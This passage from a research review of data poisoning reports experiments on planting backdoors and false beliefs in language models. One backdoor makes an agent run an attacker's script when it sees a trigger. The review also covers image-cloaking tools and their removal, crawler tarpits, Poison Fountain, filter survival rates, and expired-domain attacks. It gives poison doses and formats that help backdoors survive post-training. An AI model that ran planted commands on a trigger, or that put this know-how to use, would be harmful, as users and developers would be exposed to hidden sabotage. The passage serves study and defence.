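*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes an attempt to plant a similar backdoor during pretraining, which would make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The experimenters pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then gave each model three stages of clean post-training, using example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for completed tasks.

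They tried two triggers. One was ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request, a company's name in a file path. The other was a string so rare that the attacker would have to place it where the agent reads it. The experimenters gave each test prompt to the agent 32 times and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. These are the averages after all post-training:

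| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers, and post-training did little to reduce it. On prompts without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The experimenters suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. If so, much larger models could be more vulnerable, but the evidence covers only three sizes, and results varied a lot between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, success over 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84%.

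The test prompts probably explain part of why the rare trigger did worse, even though clean text never contradicts it. With the ordinary trigger, users asked the agent to set up software, and running a downloaded script is a normal way to do that. With the rare trigger, they asked for unrelated tasks, and the experimenters excluded requests for downloads and installations, so the malicious command was a much stranger response.

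How the poisoned documents were written also mattered a great deal, so their number alone means little. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, these documents gave 92.7%, while documents that showed sample conversations gave 3.2%.

These doses were also far larger than Souly and colleagues'. At the stated rates, 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs, which covered every model size. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, and with 50,000 on 0.8%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in a smaller dataset. These are single runs and the differences may be noise, but they give no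 sign of a constant number that works at every size. Souly and colleagues' 250-document result clearly does not carry over to every backdoor.

### A brand preference without a trigger

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach the training data, also tested how such comments affect a model. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one car maker, aircraft maker or vaccine maker over a rival. They then pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with this text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, they used 20 new questions to measure how often a model gave the answer favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. A model trained without the planted text did so about half the time.

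At 0.1%, the poison shifted this figure by about 19 points in the largest model, from 52.5% to 71.5%. At 0.001%, the shift was 11.2 points in the largest model and only 3.0 in the smallest. This might suggest that larger models are easier to influence, but Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as many poisoned tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. Converting the shares into tokens makes most of the difference disappear:

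| Parameters | Share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The second pair fits less well than the others, but overall the shift follows the number of altered examples much more closely than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues don't present their results this way. If this reading is right, number matters more than share for a preference that most of the training data doesn't address, as well as for backdoors.

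The 260,000 tokens are more text than they may seem, roughly 5,000 comments, since a question with its answer has about 50 tokens. Each experiment used only 40 different texts, so the model saw each of them well over 100 times. As the amount of poison increased, the shift levelled off at about 20 points, and no model came close to favouring the promoted company every time.

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety data, and this post-training removed most of the effect. At the 0.1% dose, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, and to 0.9 and 2.6 in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the largest model, the remaining shift was between 2 and 4 points at every dose, so a hundred times as much poison made no lasting difference. With so few test questions, shifts of this size are hard to tell from zero. Text without question-and-answer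 labels, which looks most like genuine comments, left no shift in the largest model.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

In a better-known test without a trigger, Alber and colleagues had a chatbot write articles containing harmful medical advice and mixed them into a public training set (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Their main result, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles.

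The 2,000 has a different origin from the document count in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The supplement by Alber and colleagues describes a training program that drew text from the false articles at a set frequency to reach a chosen share of the tokens. The articles averaged about 600 tokens, so 2,000 appears to be that share converted into a rough number of articles. Alber and colleagues did not vary the number and the share separately.

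Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports the researchers' estimate that an attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes the same share of altered articles in a dataset 20 times as large. If the number of articles matters rather than their share, 2,000 might be enough, but nobody has tested either figure.

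Alber and colleagues measured harm by having reviewers read hundreds of passages that the models had written from short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by a word like "risks". The models had 1.3 or 4 billion parameters and, unlike finished chatbots, were not trained to follow instructions. For the larger model, 0.001% was the lowest dose that significantly increased harmful answers. In a separate test, they took a model that had received a 0.1% dose, fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, and found no significant reduction in harm. They call their tests of remedies rudimentary, but the result contrasts with that of Graf and colleagues, whose fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference even though the data were not chosen to correct it.

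The number of altered examples needed to instill a false belief may depend on how much accurate text the training set contains on the same subject. According to the same Ars Technica article, the medical topics in the study averaged well over 200,000 mentions each in the training set. There is a great deal of accurate text about a common vaccine, but there may be almost none about an obscure drug. None of these experiments varied the amount of accurate text.

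### Does the trigger explain the difference?

In larger models, post-training removed less of the agent backdoor but more of the brand preference. One explanation is that only the backdoor had a trigger. Post-training data do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that this can't be the whole explanation. Their backdoor for harmful requests had a trigger but did not survive post-training, while their product preferences survived without one. What post-training teaches seems to matter more here. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply, but it contains little about product choices such as which printer to buy. A trigger also didn't guarantee survival in the agent study, where documents that showed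 the rare trigger in sample conversations left almost no backdoor after post-training, even at 0.1%.

But Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning data presumably contained little about cars and vaccines either, and the preference faded. Their poison was more repetitive than that of Zhang and colleagues, who used 100 comparisons with 40 questions each. A model that has memorised a few dozen texts may carry less of a preference into a chat than one that has seen the same preference expressed in many ways. Varied prose worked better in the agent study, which is consistent with this, but nobody has tested whether the same holds for preferences.

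The measures also differ. Counting a success whenever at least one of 32 attempts works makes a rare behaviour look common. The rare trigger's rate is 10.5% by that measure, but only 1.8% on a single attempt. Averaging over questions makes a small effect look like nothing. The 32-attempt figure may be the right one for an attacker who needs one success among many users, but it isn't comparable to a shift in an average preference.

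None of these studies ran a direct test, which would plant the same preference in the same models with and without a trigger, using the same dose and post-training. For now, it is reasonable to think that a trigger makes a behaviour easier to learn and harder to notice, but not that it determines whether the behaviour survives post-training.

### The dose for each aim

The evidence is strongest for narrow behaviour with a trigger. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, and between about 15 and 1,000 examples can plant one during fine-tuning. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on large datasets for protection. But the same few hundred documents failed to plant a more complicated backdoor in an agent, and no one has published a count for models close in size to the leading chatbots. It is also uncertain whether backdoors planted with the least poisoned data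 survive post-training. The smallest amount known to leave a working gibberish backdoor after post-training is Zhang and colleagues' 1 million tokens, more than twice what 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain.

To change a model's general belief, a poisoner apparently needs thousands of texts rather than hundreds, and even then only shifts the probabilities of the model's answers without reliably controlling them. Small studies have produced conflicting results on whether the shift survives post-training, but they used different poisoned data and different post-training. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters.

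None of these experiments measures how many altered examples it takes to make a model worse overall. They do show that a lot of poison can leave general ability intact. In the agent study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean model scored 58.3%. However, the half a million poisoned documents in that study were written to leave ordinary behaviour alone, so the result is weak evidence about text written to do damage. For overall degradation, the poisoned share of the data probably does matter. Someone who wants a model to write worse code for everybody has to counteract the working code in the dataset, which gets harder the more of it there is.

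## Images altered to mislead image models

Artists can't control who trains on the drawings they post online, but they can alter the files before posting them. Image cloaking means changing an image's pixels slightly so that a model misreads it while people see little difference. The two best-known cloaking tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the same University of Chicago lab. Glaze hides an artist's style from people who want a model to copy it. Nightshade corrupts what a model learns about a concept, such as dogs or castles. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) traces both tools to a 2022 online meeting of artists. At that meeting, the illustrator Karla Ortiz told Ben Zhao, who co-leads the lab, that she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever somebody typed her name as a prompt.

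### From pixels to features

The image generators that these tools target learn from an image's features rather than directly from its pixels. In the design that *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes, a feature extractor Φ turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers, its features Φ(x). Another part of the model, G, turns the caption s into a list of the same kind, G(s), and training adjusts G until G(s) is close to Φ(x). When a user types a prompt, G computes features for it and a decoder turns these into a picture.

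A cloaking tool interferes with the first step. It takes a target image t in a different style, or of a different object, and looks for a pixel change δ that solves

minimise D(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)), subject to V(x, x + δ) ≤ p

D is the distance between two lists of features, V estimates how different two images look to a person, and p is the limit on visible change. The search works much like training, except that the tool adjusts the pixels instead of the model's parameters. A higher p makes the cloak stronger but more visible.

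A change too faint to notice can move the features very far because many tiny shifts can add up. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose that a feature adds up all of them, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. If the tool shifts every number by one step in whichever direction raises the feature, the feature rises by 786,432 steps. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by only about √786,432 ≈ 887 steps. A calculated pattern can therefore have almost 900 times the effect of equally faint random noise. Real extractors are more complicated, but they also combine many pixels into each feature.

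A model trained on the altered image and its true caption learns to associate the caption with the altered image's features, which are close to those of a different, target image. If the caption names the artist and the target is a cubist painting, the model links the artist's name with cubism. This is a form of clean-label poisoning, because the caption correctly describes what people see.

### Glaze hides a style

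Someone can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an open image generator on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Glaze, released in March 2023, alters pictures and is meant to prevent this kind of copying. The Glaze Project, the Chicago team's website, gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model would treat as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

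Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results of Glaze, because they considered artists' opinion the only reliable measure of whether a style had been copied. Of those surveyed, 92% found the changes to the images small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and 93% rated the protection successful. With only a quarter of an artist's online work altered, 87.2% still rated it successful. Glaze does little for styles that a generator can already imitate from its original training, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's, because a copyist doesn't need the artist's new files.

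### Nightshade corrupts a concept

Nightshade gives a picture of a dog the features of, say, a cat but leaves its caption unchanged. A model that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 poisoned images let them control what Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, produced for one prompt.

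The Nightshade paper gives two reasons why so few poisoned images are enough. First, even a training set of billions of images generally has only thousands for any one concept, and only those counteract the poison. Second, the poisoned images are much more consistent than ordinary photographs of, for example, dogs. Nightshade moves them towards typical pictures of the wrong concept, made by an image generator, so they all pull the model in nearly the same direction.

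The figure of 100 comes from an experiment that continued training a finished model on 100,000 images. If one caption in 2,000 mentions castles, a set of that size contains about 50 clean pictures of castles, and 100 poisoned ones outnumber them two to one. At the same rate, LAION, a public collection of 5 billion images, would contain 2.5 million pictures of castles. The result is good evidence about poisoning a rare subject, or a model that a developer updates with a modest batch of new pictures. It is much weaker evidence about poisoning a common concept in a model trained from scratch on billions of images.

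The damage also spreads to related concepts. A model that has learned the wrong features for "dog" also draws puppies badly, because the model gives similar captions similar features. Shan and colleagues found that if they poisoned enough unrelated prompts, the model's images deteriorated for every prompt.

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that image cloaking was the main countermeasure to AI training discussed in Reddit communities devoted to the dispute over AI. Chicago magazine reported that by March 2025, Glaze had been downloaded over 5 million times and Nightshade over 2 million. These figures don't measure how many cloaked images people published, or how many ended up in a training set.

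### Redrawing the picture

The optimisation limits how much of the picture a cloak can change, so a trainer may be able to remove the cloak and keep the art by redrawing the image with slightly different pixels.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked images from each of ten artists. They then showed five paid online annotators two pictures for each of ten prompts, one from this model and one from a model fine-tuned on the uncloaked originals. Annotators would prefer the first picture half the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

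The most effective removal method added random noise and then ran an upscaler, a model trained to enlarge pictures and remove noise. The added noise obscures the cloak's pattern, and the upscaler fills in what clean pictures usually contain. Afterward, the median artist's score was about 40% or higher for each tool. The method worked as well for living artists whose work the generator had learned little about (43.5%) as for famous historical ones (42.2%).

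Glaze scored 30% even when the experimenters made no attempt to remove it. They calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied a score of at most 10%, and think the gap probably arose because they used a different, widely available fine-tuning script. Artists cannot control which script a copyist uses. But protection varied greatly among the ten artists, and some kept much more than the median suggests.

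In its reply, the Glaze Project compares the method to firing a shotgun at a picture and having a model fill in the holes. Removing more of the cloak also removes more of the artist's own detail, and the team found that faces and heavily textured work suffered most. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but Hönig and colleagues' annotators compared finished imitations, so any lost detail already counted against the method. Artists might have noticed more, but most of those the experimenters approached did not want to help expose the tools' limits. Hönig and colleagues answer that most people who buy art are not artists either.

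The Glaze Project then released version 2.1, with changes meant to counter the upscaling method. The project says that this version protects better than earlier ones but that results still vary a lot by style.

Removal has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, prompted general-purpose image editors to clean up protected pictures. One test used 19 Van Gogh paintings cloaked with Mist. They fine-tuned an older image generator on the paintings, before and after cleaning, and used a classifier to identify the style of the pictures it generated. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three answers for 1.3% of the generated pictures when the training images were still cloaked, and for 74.6% after FLUX, an open image model, had cleaned them. With a specialised removal method, the figure was 48.2%.

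The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the pictures even after cleaning, so the imitation was far from perfect, and Van Gogh is an easy case because generators can already imitate his style. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen the cloaks made by a tool that protects photographs of faces. They ran the cleaning model at every step while computing the pattern, but only 17% of the new cloaks survived cleaning.

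These experiments used newer models, including the GPT-4o image model that OpenAI released in 2025, only to clean the pictures. The models trained on the pictures were versions of Stable Diffusion from around 2022. The experiments therefore don't show whether current models are less vulnerable to Glaze and Nightshade even without cleaning. They could be, because a cloak computed for one feature extractor may have less effect on a generator that uses another.

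### LightShed finds the pattern

Redrawing every picture in a web-scale dataset would be expensive, but a trainer who could tell which pictures were cloaked would need to redraw only those. In The Markup's interview *Meet Nightshade a tool empowering artists to fight back against AI* (2023), Shawn Shan, who wrote the code for both tools, said his team had designed Nightshade to make bad data very hard to separate from good.

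The detector in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones in the test. It relies on the tools being available to anyone. A trainer can run Nightshade on any number of ordinary pictures and get an exact before-and-after pair for each. The Glaze Project keeps its source code private to hinder such attacks, but the pairs require only the program's output.

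*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed detects and removes a cloak, the pattern that a protection tool adds to a picture. A neural network learns to reconstruct only this pattern and ignore what the picture shows. LightShed then computes the reconstruction's entropy, a measure of how much information it contains. A clean picture should leave the reconstruction nearly blank, so high entropy indicates a cloak. LightShed then subtracts the reconstructed pattern from the picture.

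Artists using Nightshade would have to publish about 500,000 poisoned images for a single prompt to get 100 past a detector that misses 0.02% of them. This assumes that the detector has been trained on images from the version of the tool they use. A new version with a different pattern might get through until somebody trains the detector on it. Foerster and colleagues report that one trained model can recognise several kinds of cloak, which suggests that small variations would not help for long.

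Pleimling and colleagues found that LightShed did poorly against Mist. Their 15 participants compared pictures of cats from generators trained on different versions of the same images. In over 85% of comparisons, they preferred pictures from the generator trained on clean images to those from the one trained on LightShed's output. But they showed no significant preference between training on clean images and training on images with Mist left on. LightShed may have spoiled the pictures in this test, or the generator may have learned well enough despite the cloak. The test used only about 20 pairs for each comparison, so it provides little evidence about Nightshade.

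### A published image cannot be changed

An artist has to alter an image before the trainer decides how to process it, so a tool that withstood every removal method known today could still fail against later ones. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in Fawkes, an earlier program from the Chicago lab for cloaking photographs of faces. The artist computes the perturbation δ once, for the extractors that exist at the time. The trainer can then choose any later extractor Φ′ and any later cleaning method C, and the cloak works only if Φ′(C(x + δ)) still gives the wrong features for the image x. It may be enough for the trainer to keep the files and wait for image models to improve, without studying the cloak.

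Updating Glaze to version 2.1 did not protect pictures that people had already downloaded with version 1 cloaks. An artist can replace an old picture with a newly cloaked copy, but a trainer may already have the old file, and web archives may keep another.

The Glaze Project accepts this reasoning and says that Glaze is not a permanent solution. But it disagrees with the conclusion, pointing out that people use spam filters and antivirus programs even though attackers eventually get past them. The comparison is only partly apt. Spam that gets past a filter usually does little harm, and improving the filter protects the user from future mail. But once a cloak fails, anyone who kept the pictures can use them to copy the style it hid.

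Even a temporary cloak has value for an artist who lives on commissions. Whether it is better than none depends on whether the artist would publish without it. Hönig and colleagues worry about people who would otherwise keep their work offline but publish it because they trust the tool. For them, a weak cloak can be worse than none. But over 95% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' Glaze survey post their work online, and many need to do so to find customers. Artists who would publish anyway lose only some time and a little image quality by using a cloak.

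The argument is also weaker against Nightshade than against Glaze. A later cleaning method lets a developer use the old pictures, but it doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. A developer who waits for better tools avoids the damage but can't use the newest pictures in the meantime.

### Raising the price of unlicensed data

In a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Nightshade a new tool artists can use to poison AI models* (2024), Nightshade's makers say they want to raise the cost of unlicensed data until licensing pictures from their creators becomes a viable alternative. They do not claim that they can stop training on scraped art. They add that developers can ignore opt-out lists without consequences.

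The argument can be written as a comparison of costs. Leaving aside legal risk, a developer has a reason to license a picture if

L < c + m × h

where L is the price of a licence, c is the average cost of checking and cleaning a scraped picture, m is the chance that a poisoned picture gets through, and h is the harm it then does. If all the scraped pictures are poisoned and LightShed works as reported, m is 0.0002. Even if every missed picture did $10 of damage, this would add only a fifth of a cent to the cost of scraping one. The argument then depends almost entirely on c, and a developer can train a detector once and use it on every picture.

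Developers can also train on old data. Shan confirmed to The Markup that Nightshade affects only pictures treated before a crawler collects them. Everything scraped before its release therefore remains usable, though it helps less with new subjects and styles.

There is little evidence that the strategy has worked. Shan and colleagues argue that poisoning would encourage licensing but do not measure the effect, and Zhao told Scientific American only that poisoning "could theoretically" lead companies to pay. Downloads show only that artists want such a tool. Good evidence that the strategy works would be a developer's accounts showing what it spends on cleaning data, or a licensing deal that the buyer attributes to poisoned pictures.

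A developer may also find it easiest to discard any image a detector flags. Artists would earn nothing from this, but their pictures would stay out of the model, which would satisfy those who mainly object to training without permission. Nightshade would then work as an opt-out notice inside the picture. But a developer who can detect the notice can also remove it, so, like other opt-out notices, it works only if the developer chooses to respect it.

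## False text and code planted on the web for crawlers

A web server can send one page to human visitors and a different one to a crawler. The crawler's page can contain anything, in any quantity, so a website owner has more freedom than an artist who cloaks a picture, who has to leave it looking the same to people. People without a website can try to plant text on somebody else's. In both cases, a model can learn from the text only if a crawler fetches it, someone stores it, and a curation pipeline keeps it.

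### Mazes for crawlers

A crawler tarpit is software that serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages. The best known, Nepenthes, came out in January 2025. Its pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, explains in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* that a typical crawler downloads a page, collects its links and downloads the linked pages too. Every link on a Nepenthes page leads to another Nepenthes page, generated on request. Nepenthes deliberately serves these pages slowly to waste the crawler's time and reduce the load on the site's server.

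Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste resources, but it can also fill its pages with babble. A Markov generator chooses each word based on which words followed the previous ones in some sample text. The babble is plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. The developer hopes that models will train on it and get worse, according to the Nepenthes website, which OSNews quotes.

Iocaine, a later tarpit modelled on Nepenthes, relies on a program that sits between a website and its visitors. The program sends generated pages to suspected AI crawlers and the real pages to everyone else. Iocaine's documentation describes it as purely a generator of garbage that leaves slowing crawlers to other software, and calls on site owners to make AI poisoning the norm.

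Crawlers do enter such mazes. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a nonexistent company, with practically unlimited pages and no limits on crawlers. It served a billion requests in five months, for almost as many different addresses. OpenAI's GPTBot made about 151 million of them and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million. A crawler that Silvers attributes to Alibaba made the most, 248 million, and identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Software that recognises crawlers only by their declared names would have sent it to the real pages.

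Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* describes a small number of publishers and online shops that are trying mazes. Simon Wistow, co-founder of the network company Fastly, says the aim is to make scraping uneconomic for the many firms that now do it for almost nothing. But a maze is more expensive to run than a simple block, since an unsophisticated bot might request 20 million pages in a few days. Frederick Jahn, who builds AI products, told Digiday that mazes are a gimmick because sites often fail to recognise stealthy crawlers as bots, so never send them into the maze.

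### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a poisoning service launched around January 2026, serves text and code that look competent but contain errors, whereas a careful reader would reject a tarpit's text at once. Owners of participating websites direct crawlers to the service, which generates a new document for every request.

The project aims to do much more than protect web pages. According to Futurism, the project uses its website to endorse the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says there that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Someone inside the project told The Register that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, which leaves only weapons. The source also said that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

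In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They found 3,312 that described some action against AI. Only 151 of those (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, though they mostly counted Nightshade as image cloaking. These figures don't measure how many people poison data, because a post qualified if it discussed a concrete tool or action in some depth, whether or not its author had used it. The keyword search also missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as opting out of training, so the true share of poisoning is probably lower.

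Poison Fountain seems to depend on very few people. Its developer wrote 54% of the posts and 23% of the comments in the Reddit community devoted to it. But a few people may be enough to run it. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site at once because the sites all draw on the same feed.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from this feed in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand. They looked for false facts, broken logic, and calls to software functions that do not exist or are used incorrectly. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program had two branches swapped, so it recorded "nothing" whenever there was a value to record. One news item described a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros,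 a team that does not exist. The researchers give no comparable rate for ordinary code, which also has bugs.

They then asked six language models to label the same documents. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three people scored 0.92 among themselves, but the models scored only 0.16 to 0.57 against the human labels. Three of the models found roughly the right overall defect rate but flagged different documents from the ones the people had flagged. The models were weakest on broken logic and misused functions, which often show only when one reads the whole document. All six were inexpensive or openly available models, and a stronger one might do better.

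### What Common Crawl stored

Companies that train chatbots do not publish what their crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl instead. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated content. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of the eight addresses: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers excluded from this total another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in their data mentioned those sites.

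The people who made the tools ran all of these sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight had no record in Common Crawl. Another site failed because it blocked AI crawlers, and another because it assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without it.

Fourteen documents in half a year is very little for an archive that adds around two billion pages a month. AI companies may have collected far more with their own crawlers, which, judging by Silvers's logs, take a great deal when nobody stops them.

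An auditor could not reliably find Poison Fountain's text in a dataset by searching for its known errors. Every defect that Zhang and colleagues confirmed appeared exactly once in their 2,000 documents, so a search for one would find only copies of the document it came from. The material that did recur was genuine, such as licence notices and the names of real functions, so finding it in a dataset would not show that it came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also tried comparing the names used in code with a list of known ones, but this flagged 61.5% of genuine names as fabricated.

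### What the filters kept

Zhang and colleagues next rebuilt four public curation pipelines and ran the planted documents through them. For code they used the pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for programming. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rates are similar because Poison Fountain's code is tidy (99.7% of it was syntactically valid) and the pipeline removes things such as duplicates, overlong lines and automatically generated files, without testing whether a program does what it should. Of the audited code documents that the pipeline kept, 65.2% were defective, a share barely lower than before filtering.

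However, StarCoder2 was trained on files from code repositories, and a page served to a web crawler doesn't get into a repository by itself. The 93.6% figure would apply if somebody uploaded the code to a repository first.

The other three pipelines belong to FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, public datasets of web text. They differed enormously:

| Text | DCLM-baseline | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
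| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |

FineWeb's pipeline keeps 33.2% of the real web pages that pass its language filter, and C4's keeps 46.8%. FineWeb's keeps a much smaller share of Poison Fountain's text, while C4's keeps about the same share. Both pipelines keep a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of unfiltered web pages, but most of those pages fail because they are not in English.

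A single rule about the form of the words, which does not detect errors, accounted for almost all of the Poison Fountain text that FineWeb's filters removed. Most of that project's text imitates technical documentation, and the same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. DCLM-baseline's 0.1% is no more reassuring, because that pipeline also rejected almost 99% of a sample taken from the finished FineWeb dataset. When Zhang and colleagues tested the pipeline's quality classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

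Format mattered just as much for tarpits. The blogger's home-made tarpit produces the same kind of babble as Nepenthes, yet 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's pipeline. In a reconstruction of its pages, changing one formatting detail raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the text remained just as meaningless.

Poisoned examples from three published attacks, which other researchers had already shown to work, passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. None of these pipelines was designed to find poison, and detectors built for that purpose work differently.

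Only one planted page is documented to have reached the released FineWeb dataset. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but they overlap with Nepenthes. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze in two of these crawls, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them in the released dataset. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter accepted it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is about 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that the rebuilt pipeline keeps, which is some evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

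### Whether poisoning as protest hits its target

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so the survival figures show that faulty documents can get into a dataset, but not how they affect a model trained on it.

Poison Fountain's documents may do little damage. General degradation probably depends on the poisoned share of the data, and Poison Fountain's share is tiny. Its documents also contain different errors, so unlike documents that plant a backdoor, they do not all train the model toward the same behavior. A model might also learn to expect such errors only in documents written in Poison Fountain's style, which would limit the damage elsewhere. These points are inferred from other experiments, and someone could test them fairly cheaply by training a small model on the feed.

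The people behind these tools argue that they have run out of gentler options. Site owners can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but 404 Media reports that companies change the names of their bots and some ignore the request. Aaron B says that people can no longer boycott or vote their way out of the situation and have to cause real pain to those in power. Wistow's defence of mazes is narrower. He told Digiday that feeding nonsense to a scraper lowers the quality of a freeloader's model but does not spread a political story. This defence is reasonable for babble but less convincing for Poison Fountain, which states false facts in fluent prose.

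Critics reply that the damage will fall on the wrong people. TechRadar, which raises concerns about hospitals and banks, adds that chatbots already make too many factual mistakes, a common complaint among their critics, and that deliberate falsehoods make the problem worse. It also notes that the big commercial systems are hard to poison because their developers clean so much of their data. If so, small developers are easier victims, since many depend on public datasets and can't afford much checking of their own. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their sources and filters, which a poisoner can study, and that it takes less poison to saturate languages with less text on the web. Researchers have found planted pages only in public collections, which are the only ones they can search.

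Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's own address returns generated content for every request, including requests for robots.txt, so a crawler that checks that file for rules gets poison instead. This undercuts an argument protesters might make, that well-behaved crawlers avoid the poison by obeying robots.txt. Common Crawl, whose archive serves academics as well as companies, collected some of it. Still, neither side has shown actual harm. TechRadar names no hospital or bank that was harmed, and Futurism names no AI company that was.

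### Expired domains and timed edits

Protesters control the content of their own websites, but someone who wants a false claim to appear in many places, or in trusted ones, needs access to other people's pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to gain that access, and dataset publishers have since made one of them harder.

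The first method is to buy expired domains that an image dataset still lists. Anyone can take over a domain when its owner stops paying for it. The buyer can then replace the picture but not its caption, which is stored in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60. One dataset was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken almost a year and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

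They bought several of the expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures, to find out whether anyone still downloaded such lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tried the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. They then looked for signs of real attacks and found none. One domain looked suspicious, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

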